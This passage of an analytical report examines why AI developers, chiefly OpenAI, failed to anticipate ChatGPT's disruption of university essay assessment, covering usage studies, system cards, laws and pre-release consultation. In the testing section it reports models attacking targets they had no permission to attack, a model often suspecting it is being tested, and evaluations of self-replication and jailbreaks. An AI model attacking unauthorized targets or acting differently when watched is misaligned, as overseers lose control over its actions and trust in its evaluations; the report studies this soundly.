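Developers have evidence that universities lack because they can analyse students' conversations with their models. In April 2025 Anthropic published an education report based on about 575,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Software selected conversations that looked like student work, and a model summarised and grouped them so that staff could study patterns without reading individual chats. In nearly half, the student sought an answer or a finished text with little back-and-forth. Some students asked for help that looked like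 cheating, such as rewording text to get past a plagiarism checker.

In September 2025, OpenAI published a usage study in which researchers used automated classifiers to sort a sample of more than a million conversations by purpose. About one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. About two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, criticise or translate text that the user supplied. This fits the British surveys, where more students edit with AI than paste in text it wrote.

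Neither study can show how much students cheat. A request for an answer may come from someone revising for an exam, and researchers can't tell from the logs whether a student handed in the text or whether the course allowed it. Anthropic's method also misses students who sign up with a personal email address, and it may count lecturers as students because they have university addresses too. Researchers would learn more by comparing students' submitted essays with chat histories that the students agreed to share.

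Both studies were also published more than two years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had the relevant records from the first day. If it had published a rough monthly count of essay requests from early 2023, universities would have had the estimate of scale that every earlier forecast lacked. The Partnership on AI has proposed that developers regularly publish usage information, incident reports and research on their models' effects on society. For education, usage figures would be most useful if they were broken down by country and month and outside researchers could check the method. A company has little reason to volunteer numbers that make its product look like a tool for cheating, so regular publication may need a rule, as the watermark did.

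### Which repairs could OpenAI have made?

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies built protections such as seatbelts around it. The comparison is helpful, but manufacturers have to fit the seatbelts. Similarly, only a developer can watermark its model's text, count the requests for essays or tell universities what is coming. OpenAI did not tell universities that ChatGPT was coming. It counted essay requests, in part, almost three years after the release, and watermarked its model's text after nearly four.

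Other corrections were outside OpenAI's control. It could not decide whether a student may use a chatbot to restructure a draft, how much an essay should count towards a degree, or which skills a graduate must show under supervision. Even with a perfect detector, universities would have had to make those decisions and do the slow, expensive work of redesigning courses and whole degrees.

Advance notice would have helped universities take simpler measures. OpenAI set ChatGPT's launch date only about two weeks ahead, when universities had already planned the term's coursework. In that time a department could have moved a December exam into a hall or warned its markers, but not redesigned a course. OpenAI could have warned universities earlier, though, by showing them sample essays from GPT-4 without revealing its product plans. It wrote in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months on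 safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, so by about September 2022 it had a model that wrote excellent essays and planned to release it early the next year.

Many universities might have ignored such a warning, as most had ignored Sharples's article that August. Sample essays from the developer would have been harder to dismiss than an outsider's forecast, though. Even a few prepared universities could have shared their exam rules and marking advice with others in January. But OpenAI would probably have understated the problem, because its staff expected few people to use a chatbot.

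## What do labs test before a release, and would those tests have caught this?

AI developers test their models far more thoroughly in 2026 than OpenAI tested ChatGPT in November 2022, but they still mostly test a model's outputs and actions. If OpenAI had run today's tests on ChatGPT, it would have found many faults, but it would not have counted the ability to write a student's essay among them.

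### The tests behind a release in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described how it tested the model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of the tests measure ability. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI uses the ExploitBench score to promote the model in the announcement, but treats it as evidence of danger in the system card.

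To test how the model handles harmful requests, OpenAI gives it difficult conversations modelled on real use and checks whether its replies break OpenAI's rules. It also checks how often the model refuses harmless requests, which it counts as a fault. Other tests use jailbreak prompts. On one set about severe biological risks, Astra refused to help 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models.

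OpenAI also tests what a model does when it can't finish a task by permitted means. One test used some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a nearby target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked that target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There, Astra did attack outside targets, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These results are hard to interpret because Astra often shows signs of suspecting a test. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found such signs in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned.

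Developers run their most elaborate tests under frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for testing for severe dangers and responding to any they find. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. One biology test has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's warning level is 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach. Astra scored 55.8%. In a cybersecurity test, Astra worked for 29 hours, found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack from them. That version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official version in just 12 more hours.

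In response to these findings, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, added monitoring, and reserved the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. Outside testers can have a similar influence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, received the next model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With one layer of protection switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all, and released the model on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model also reached the second-highest level for speeding up AI research. The assessment of these severe dangers appears near the front of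 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic's approach is similar. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers one model that the company released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. For the previous pair of models, released in June, Anthropic reported an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users and cooperating with misuse. Some customers also got early access and ran their own tests.

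### Which effects on society do these tests measure?

The test in the GPT-6 Astra card that comes closest to measuring a societal effect is the one for emotional reliance, a user's dependence on the chatbot for company or support. OpenAI runs long conversations between the model and simulated users, and checks every reply the model gives against OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two cheaper models, adds another mental-health benchmark. Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the model's replies follow the rules, not how many people come to depend on the chatbot or what happens to their friendships.

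The Astra card also has a section on users under 18, most of whom are presumably at school. OpenAI says there that AI can help teenagers learn, but it tests for sexual material, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, none of which concerns schoolwork. The card has no section on education, employment or bias, so it does not measure any societal effect in the sense used here. The safeguards and assessments that Anthropic describes also concern the model's own conduct, that is, whether it deceives, cooperates with misuse or helps with dangerous biology.

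Developers study education and work in separate publications, such as the usage studies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, but no release has to wait for them. A frontier safety framework can hold up a release, but it is designed for much larger disasters. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Universities' trouble with essays was widespread but far below that level.

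### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI once covered more social ground. It published the *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and divided the risks into twelve areas:

1. false statements, or "hallucinations"
2. harmful content
3. unfair treatment of different groups
4. disinformation and influence operations
5. conventional and unconventional weapons
6. privacy
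7. cybersecurity
8. risky emergent behaviour, such as seeking power
9. interactions with other systems
10. economic impacts
11. acceleration of AI development
12. overreliance

At least three of these concern the model's wider effects: its economic impacts, the race between developers, and overreliance, which means trusting or depending on the model too much. OpenAI consulted outside experts and asked forecasters how the release might affect competition between labs. On overreliance, it warned that people who depend on the model may fail to develop new skills or may lose important ones. The Turkish maths experiment, which began about six months later, found a similar result.

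OpenAI warned about lost skills but did not measure them, and its warning did not mention university assessment. By contrast, it reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI's tests have since become much more precise, but the Astra card leaves out several of the social topics that the GPT-4 card discussed.

The same technical report listed results from many exams. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. People with experience of marking such work also graded essays by both models for the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Both got 4 out of 6, about the median for human candidates. So OpenAI had already paid people to mark essays by a model from the same series as the one behind ChatGPT,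 and they had given it an ordinary pass.

OpenAI presented these scores as evidence of ability and drew no conclusion about what exams or essays would still prove about a student. It did predict that GPT-4 would affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal services. A reader could have inferred from the table alone that if a model gets a median mark for an essay, the same mark on an unsupervised essay no longer shows that a person wrote it.

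### Why a request for an essay passes every test

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that whether a text does harm often depends on how someone uses it, so it concentrated on content that could be harmful in any context. This is a sensible rule for bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. But whether a history essay does harm depends on the context, and the model's reply looks the same whether a teacher wants an example for class or a student wants to hand it in.

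The table follows a request for a 1,500-word history essay through the kinds of test in the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Test | What counts as a fault | The essay request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Helping with something forbidden | The topic is harmless |
| Excessive refusal | Turning down a harmless request | Refusing would be the fault |
| Jailbreaks | A trick gets round the safeguards | The student needs no trick |
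| Factual errors | False statements | Fewer errors make a better essay |
| Behaviour under pressure | Breaking rules to finish a task | The model simply does as it is told |
| Severe dangers | Substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks | No such help |

Two of these tests reward behavior that makes this problem worse. A model that refused to write essays, or attached a warning about academic honesty to each one, would score worse on the test for excessive refusal. A model that invents fewer sources scores better on factual accuracy, but its essays are harder for a lecturer to identify as machine-written. Developers reduce refusals and invented sources because both changes help most users.

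If OpenAI had put ChatGPT through the 2026 programme before launch, it would probably have found the jailbreaks that users discovered in the first days, and might have delayed the release to fix them. A model as weak as GPT-3.5 would have scored low on the severe dangers and so needed no special safeguards. Students would have got a more polished chatbot, perhaps a few months later, and universities would have had no warning about essays.

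### How much developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers across the industry publish. They collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly independent studies and leaderboards. They then scored the reporting on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. Each topic got a score from 0 to 3:

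- 0 if the report contained no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for independent studies topic by topic, so a study usually entered the sample because it had evaluated that topic, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. But the developers' average is also low in absolute terms, below the score for a vague mention. Among selected developers, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

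Reporting has also declined in some areas. Meta published detailed bias results for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Only about 8% of their reports covered the labour behind data and content moderation. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully developers reported their evaluations, not how good the evaluations were. Developers may also run tests that they never publish.

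To find out why reporting was so uneven, the researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies pay attention to toxic content because it threatens their reputation. A third said that companies say nothing about the environment because it has become a "touchy subject". Others cited practical obstacles, such as shortages of staff and good methods. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but they help explain why nobody tested ChatGPT's effect on coursework, since such a test would not have helped to sell the product and no law required it.

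Even this broad survey leaves out the kind of effect that ChatGPT had on universities. It uses a 2023 scheme by Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, and her colleagues. The scheme separates properties of the model from effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and work. Reuel and colleagues studied only the model's properties, because effects on society depend on how people use the model. This limit is reasonable for a study of release reports, but it means that a developer could score 3 on all seven topics without having asked anything about universities.

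### Risks that developers list and harms that occur

Another way to find blind spots is to compare the risks that developers write down with the harms that later make the news. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, does this with model cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. A model card describes a model, usually more briefly than a system card. In July 2024 the site had about 461,000 model cards, and only 14% had a section on risks. Most of those sections still contained the blank template, and 96% were exact copies of others.

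The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into seven categories. They compared the results with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Bias and technical failures made up about 81% of the risks that developers mentioned, but only 51% of the incidents. The table shows the other five categories.

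| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers pay too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Using ChatGPT to write student essays could count as malicious use, overreliance or social harm, and developers rarely mention any of the three. Developers see a model's errors every day, but they seldom see how people use its correct answers.

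The database relies on news reports, which suit sudden events with an identifiable victim, so the low share of social harms among the incidents does not show that researchers worry about them too much. Rao and colleagues point out that effects on whole systems take longer to appear and are harder to trace. Counting incidents also ignores their size. The student cheating of 2022 counts as one incident (Incident 339), as does a warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear spray. The study is only indirect evidence about the leading labs, because few of the cards on Hugging Face come from them.

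### What the law requires developers to assess

If developers test mainly what helps sales or what the law requires, the law's wording matters a lot. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Problems with university assessment meet none of these conditions. The total burden may be large, but it is spread over thousands of institutions and several years, and is mostly staff time.

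New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own framework, but has no reason to ask about effects on schools if that framework is about catastrophes.

European law allows for a broader range of risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A code of practice from July 2025, separate from the later one on marking AI-generated text, explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.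 They must also consider whether their model poses others.

A lawyer could argue that the disruption of education is a systemic risk because it harms society as a whole and spreads widely, as the Act requires. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. By 2026 many cheap models can write a passable essay, so a developer could reply that its newest one adds little. Since developers make the first list of risks, most would probably leave education out unless regulators asked them to include it. The Act separately classes software for marking students or detecting cheating in exams as high-risk, which puts duties on the makers of those tools. A general chatbot doesn't fall into that class merely because students use it to cheat.

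The original ChatGPT would probably have fallen outside most of these rules. California's law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 300 times fewer, and GPT-3.5 was almost certainly well below the limit too. Lawmakers use computing power as a rough measure of danger, which may work for weapons but works badly for essays, because a model needs to write only as well as an average student.

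### Can anyone test a general-purpose model for every setting?

Developers can reasonably reply that people use a chatbot for contracts, recipes, tax returns and thousands of other things, and that no company can study its effect on every institution involved. Reuel and colleagues partly agree. They write that developers of base models often don't know enough about how people will apply them. On this view, universities should assess the risk to essays, just as hospitals should assess medical uses.

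The reply is right about uses that nobody has thought of, but OpenAI had named fraudulent essays as a misuse in 2020. OpenAI also knew a good deal about the setting, because it released ChatGPT as a product rather than just a base model for other companies to build on. It designed the web page, opened it to the public and decided what ChatGPT would answer.

Developers also choose some settings to test. The GPT-6 Astra card gives results on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of questions that clinicians might ask. OpenAI tests how its model performs for people who work in hospitals, even though it doesn't run any. Health is a good place to start because a wrong medical answer can kill someone. But a developer can test a few important settings without testing all of them, and coursework would have been an obvious choice.

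The test would have taken little work. OpenAI could have mixed 50 essays by the model with 50 by students and asked two experienced lecturers to mark each one and say whether a machine had written it. At 20 minutes per essay, the two would have needed about 67 hours in total. Scarfe and colleagues later ran a more demanding version with GPT-4, and the markers missed almost all of its scripts. GPT-3.5 would have done somewhat worse, but EduRef's small trial suggests that many of its essays would have passed.

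A result like that would have covered the model's part in the effect, but not how many students would use ChatGPT, which OpenAI greatly underestimated. The company would also have had no rule for what to do next. A score of 31% on the virology test is a warning level, and OpenAI's framework sets out the safeguards that must follow if a model proves dangerous. The framework has no such level for essays that markers cannot recognise, so staff in a hurry to launch could have read the result as good news about the model's writing. OpenAI could have set a modest rule, such as sharing the result with universities before the launch.

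## Whom do labs consult before a release?

In August 2022, three months before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI asked a community-college writing teacher to test how well its next model, GPT-4, could write academic prose. Around the same time, it gave GPT-4 to Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons online. The teacher and Khan Academy both understood that students could use such a model to cheat, but they had agreed to keep GPT-4 secret, so they could not show schools and universities what was coming. Nothing suggests that either could have delayed a release.

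### Five groups

Developers consult five kinds of people about a new model or product. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's practice, because the company and several of its testers have described it.

| Group | What they see | When | Confidentiality | How they can influence a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hired as testers | Early versions of the model | Up to seven months before | Non-disclosure agreement | They report faults to the developer |
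| Outside evaluators, including government institutes | Versions the developer chooses | Months or weeks before | Varies, and some publish reports | The developer may fix what they find |
| Early-access customers | A model to build products on | Up to seven months before | Non-disclosure agreement, in Khan Academy's case | They report faults and design their own safeguards |
| Standing advisory councils | Plans for products and policies | At regular meetings | Terms not published | They can object |
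| The public | The finished product | After release | None | They can complain or stop using it |

None of these groups had a veto in any of the cases described below. When Sherwood News interviewed four of OpenAI's testers, no US federal law governed such testing, so each company devised its own process.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that more than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, law, healthcare and education. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*. Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, fees for the whole programme would have been between $50,000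 and $200,000, so money can't have been the main obstacle to hiring a few more people.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its choice of experts was biased. The experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought its way of finding them probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. OpenAI later recruited more widely. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it used more than 100 testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*.

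Several of the 14 testers in Murgia's list were university professors. A bias towards academics should have helped OpenAI anticipate the essay problem, since academics mark essays, but it had recruited these professors for other expertise, such as chemistry or offensive language. OpenAI also decides what its outside testers examine, which versions they see and what form their reports take. A chemist asked to test a model for nerve agents therefore has little reason to report that it could also write a passing first-year essay.

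Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI had been rigorous. But Aviv Ovadya, who studies AI's effects on society and democracy, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing had to go further.

### What OpenAI asked a writing teacher to do

The writing teacher was Anna Mills, an English instructor at the College of Marin in California. She described the work in a March 2023 article for university staff, *ChatGPT Just Got Better. What Does That Mean for Our Writing Assignments?* Mills (2023) recalls that OpenAI had noticed her posts about text generators and the teaching of writing, some of them on its own developer forum. OpenAI staff therefore evidently read some threads on the subject in the forum where bakztfuture predicted that GPT-3 would take over campuses.

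Mills lists herself in her CV as a "Learning Impacts Red Teaming Consultant" from August to December 2022. She tested GPT-4 on typical college essay assignments, using different styles of prompt. She then wrote OpenAI a detailed report on academic integrity and the learning students might lose, and called for a watermark in the model's text.

Her article shows what a teacher could find out with early access:

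- GPT-4's prose was more precise and varied than GPT-3's, and it connected ideas better. It was still often formulaic, and it sometimes invented facts and sources.
- Lecturers could not protect an assignment by requiring quotations or recent sources, because a student could paste those into the prompt.
- Personal and reflective writing was no safer. GPT-4 produced a "pretty decent pseudo-reflection on the writing process", which is close to one of the tasks that Sharples had recommended as hard to fake.
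- GPT-4 was bad at imitating a particular student. Asked to continue a piece that contained small errors, it wrote flawless English. Told to make mistakes, it put a few glaring ones in the first paragraph and then stopped.

The last result gave teachers some hope, because a lecturer who knew a student's earlier work might notice the change. Mills expected later models to remove that clue.

Mills's contract is the best evidence that OpenAI took the essay problem seriously before ChatGPT existed. The company had named fraudulent essays as a risk in 2020, and two years later it paid a specialist to investigate them. Murgia also reports that the GPT-4 testers examined whether the model could help with plagiarism, and lists Mills as "testing for learning loss". Someone at the company had therefore thought about students. But Mills was hired to test GPT-4, and there is no record that the people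 preparing ChatGPT read her findings. She worked for OpenAI until December, so her report may even have arrived after ChatGPT's launch.

It's also hard to find any effect of her advice. OpenAI thanked Mills in the GPT-4 system card, but left essays and academic integrity out of its list of risks. The card's warning that users may lose important skills may draw on her report, though the card doesn't cite her. The kind of watermark she called for did not reach ChatGPT's text until October 2026.

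Other testers had more influence. Andrew White, a chemist, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, and OpenAI changed the model before release so that it would not do this for the public. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses, saw the answers become considerably safer during the months of testing. OpenAI could deal with both problems by training GPT-4 to refuse such requests, but training it to refuse to write essays was not a practical way to address Mills's concern.

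The non-disclosure agreement allowed Mills to speak about models that were already public. In September 2022 she started an online collection of resources on text generators and the teaching of writing, which included sample essays by GPT-3. But the agreement prevented her from showing colleagues the essays that would have worried them most.

### Khan Academy's early access

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, heard from OpenAI at about the same time. His book *How AI Will Revolutionize Education (and Why That's a Good Thing)* dates an email from Greg Brockman and Sam Altman to the summer of 2022. *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* (2023), a summary of a podcast interview, says he got access in August and spent six months under a non-disclosure agreement. Piedmont Exedra's *AI in school* (2023) reported that March that he had been working with OpenAI for six months, which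 points to September. OpenAI confirms only that the testing began in 2022. The exact month is uncertain, but Khan's accounts all put his first contact with OpenAI before ChatGPT's release.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told a conference in December 2023 that his team realised on their first weekend with GPT-4 that students could use it to cheat (Sternlicht, 2023, *Khan Academy’s founder says AI ‘coaches’ will soon submit essays to teachers*). He said this a year after ChatGPT had made cheating front-page news, so hindsight may have shaped his account. The safeguards in Khanmigo, the tutor that Khan Academy built on GPT-4 and announced in March 2023, make his account more credible. Khanmigo let teachers control what students could ask and automatically flagged inappropriate use.

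Khan Academy could influence the model as well as its own product. Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids* reports that Khan Academy staff told OpenAI that GPT-4 was getting mathematics wrong, and that OpenAI's developers traced the errors to badly labelled training data and fixed them. Such errors hurt both the customer and the developer, so both had reason to correct them. By contrast, Khan Academy's safeguards against cheating could protect only Khanmigo, not the general chatbot that students could open in another window.

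OpenAI consulted an education organisation, Khan Academy, before ChatGPT's launch, as a partner that would build a product. Khan Academy teaches, but universities don't award degrees based on essays written for it. School administrators became involved much later. In *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, Khan describes showing the tool to "a handful of public school administrators" a few weeks before GPT-4's release, when New York City's schools had already blocked ChatGPT.

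Mills came closest to being responsible for assessment, since she set and marked her own students' essays, but she did not decide her college's rules. Neither OpenAI's system card nor the accounts by Mills, Khan and Murgia mention an exam board, a university's head of assessment or an education regulator.

### What outside evaluators could hold up

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit that tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC found that it could not do so effectively.

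However, ARC never had the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task). OpenAI wrote in the system card, published the day it released GPT-4, that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released model's abilities. OpenAI released the model before this test of a potentially catastrophic danger was finished, so an unfinished study of coursework would hardly have delayed the launch.

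Outside evaluators have since had more effect. For example, SecureBio's findings in October 2026 led OpenAI to supply a safer variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI still decided what to change and when to release it.

### A council that voted no

OpenAI set up a standing group of advisers in October 2025, nearly three years after it released ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reports that the group had eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising the company, asking questions and helping define healthy use of AI. The announcement limits the council's power by stating, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

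The council has influenced some details. Before it formally existed, several future members advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and on the wording of messages to parents whose teenager seems to be in distress. The council also worked with OpenAI on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

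In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on "adult mode", which would allow sexually explicit text conversations. The members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get round the age checks. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says that OpenAI kept working on the feature anyway. By March the company had postponed the launch indefinitely, but it maintained that it would still release the feature.

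The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI had other reasons too. Its age-detection system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* describes growing resistance inside the company. Still, the council heard about a specific product before its release and objected as a body, and the public found out, none of which happened over student essays when ChatGPT was released in 2022.

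OpenAI now talks to educators as well, mostly about products that students already use. Education Next's *Educators Must Adapt to AI, but They Need Help* gives a professor's account of a faculty roundtable that OpenAI held with about a dozen other attendees. OpenAI's education team listened to their worries about motivation and academic integrity, then presented its vision of an "AI Native Institution". The professor left "feeling really depressed". OpenAI has also worked with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford education group on ways to measure learning over time, and a randomised trial is under way. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to give the resulting tools to schools and universities. This research may produce better evidence than any council could, but it gives educators no say over a launch.

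Mills has meanwhile turned to public pressure, with an open letter in early 2026 asking OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity to stop their AI agents from posing as students and completing whole online courses, according to AcademicJobs' *Anna Mills*.

### Why consult so few people?

Secrecy is the most serious reason not to consult universities before a release. OpenAI worried that news of GPT-4 would speed up the race between developers, and forecasters it hired predicted that a quieter launch would slow it. If OpenAI had briefed hundreds of universities in the autumn of 2022, the news would have reached rivals and reporters within days. But examiners routinely keep exam papers secret for months, and a small group of them would have been no more likely to leak than the 50 experts OpenAI did trust.

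Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The ChatGPT team had about two weeks between deciding to launch and launching, which was too little for a proper consultation, but the GPT-4 team had about seven months.

Nobody speaks for everyone who marks essays, and a developer that consults one lecturer learns only that person's opinion. But university associations such as the Russell Group and Australia's Group of Eight already existed, and both gave their members' position on AI within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *Education Week*, a newspaper for teachers, sought teachers' views on a smaller scale. For *What Do Teachers Think About an AI Model That Writes Essays?*, Kwapo (2022) had teachers try GPT-3 in the month that OpenAI hired Mills. The newspaper's coverage that month included a call for companies to "bring teachers to the conversation".

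If OpenAI had given a few examiners a week with GPT-4, asking them only whether it wrote well could have misled the company. Mills felt "amazement and dread" at first, but these faded after a week or so as she noticed the model's weaknesses. She knew she was reading a machine's work, whereas the markers at the University of Reading did not, and they missed 94% of GPT-4's scripts. Examiners would therefore have had to mark scripts without knowing which were GPT-4's.

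Examiners could also have answered questions that could not be settled by studying ChatGPT's text: how much of a degree depended on unsupervised work, when departments set the next term's assessments, and how long it would take to book halls for supervised exams. OpenAI could have worked out from their answers that a launch at the end of November would come after universities had set their coursework. The examiners could not have predicted any better than OpenAI how many students would sign up.

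Any of this could have helped universities only if someone had been free to share it with them. OpenAI could have allowed that in Mills's contract, for instance by letting her show some of GPT-4's essays to university associations in confidence.

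## Why do effects like this appear only after release?

Testing a model shows what it can do, but ChatGPT's effect on university essays also depended on who used it, what users told one another, how many machine-written essays students handed in and how universities marked them. Much of this was hard to know in advance, and OpenAI also had little to gain from finding out. Each of these explanations fits part of the record.

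### A free and simple interface

A few students were using GPT-3 for coursework before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT gave the same ability to people who would never have looked for it on a website for programmers. Kahn compares ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator. Web browsers had existed since 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Navigator appeared in 1994.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, Contractor and Reyes (2025) asked students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, when they had first used AI for academic work. Their paper, *Generative AI in Higher Education*, reports that only 9.4% had done so before spring 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first weeks. The share reached about 40% in 2023 and 82.7% by autumn 2024. Of the students who used AI, 88.1% used the free version of ChatGPT and only 11.4% paid for any AI service. About a quarter of the college's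 students took part, and they reported these dates from memory. Models also improved during those two years, so the interface can't explain the whole rise.

In a January 2023 interview, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had offered the underlying model to programmers for about ten months and had expected one of them to build a chatbot. According to a note in the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a simpler explanation for why nobody did is that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots. It had also banned essay-writing products. OpenAI's experience with the API therefore came mostly from uses that its rules permitted, yet the ChatGPT team relied on that experience when it judged the model safe enough to release.

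### Abilities and uses that surprise developers

Nine months before ChatGPT's release, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that releases surprise developers because they can predict a model's overall performance but not its specific abilities, what people will ask of it or how it will reply.

Developers measure a model's overall performance by its loss, the average error in predicting text. The loss falls smoothly as they add parameters, training data and computing power in the right proportions, so they can estimate in advance how much better a larger model will perform overall. Particular abilities are harder to predict, just as one day's weather is harder to predict than the average for a season. They can appear abruptly, and Ganguli and colleagues give three examples.

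| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google's models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

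Some of this abruptness may come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and counts as correct only if all three digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, its score on whole sums rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. A pass mark has a similar effect. A model's essays can improve gradually for years, but students have no reason to hand them in until they are good enough to pass.

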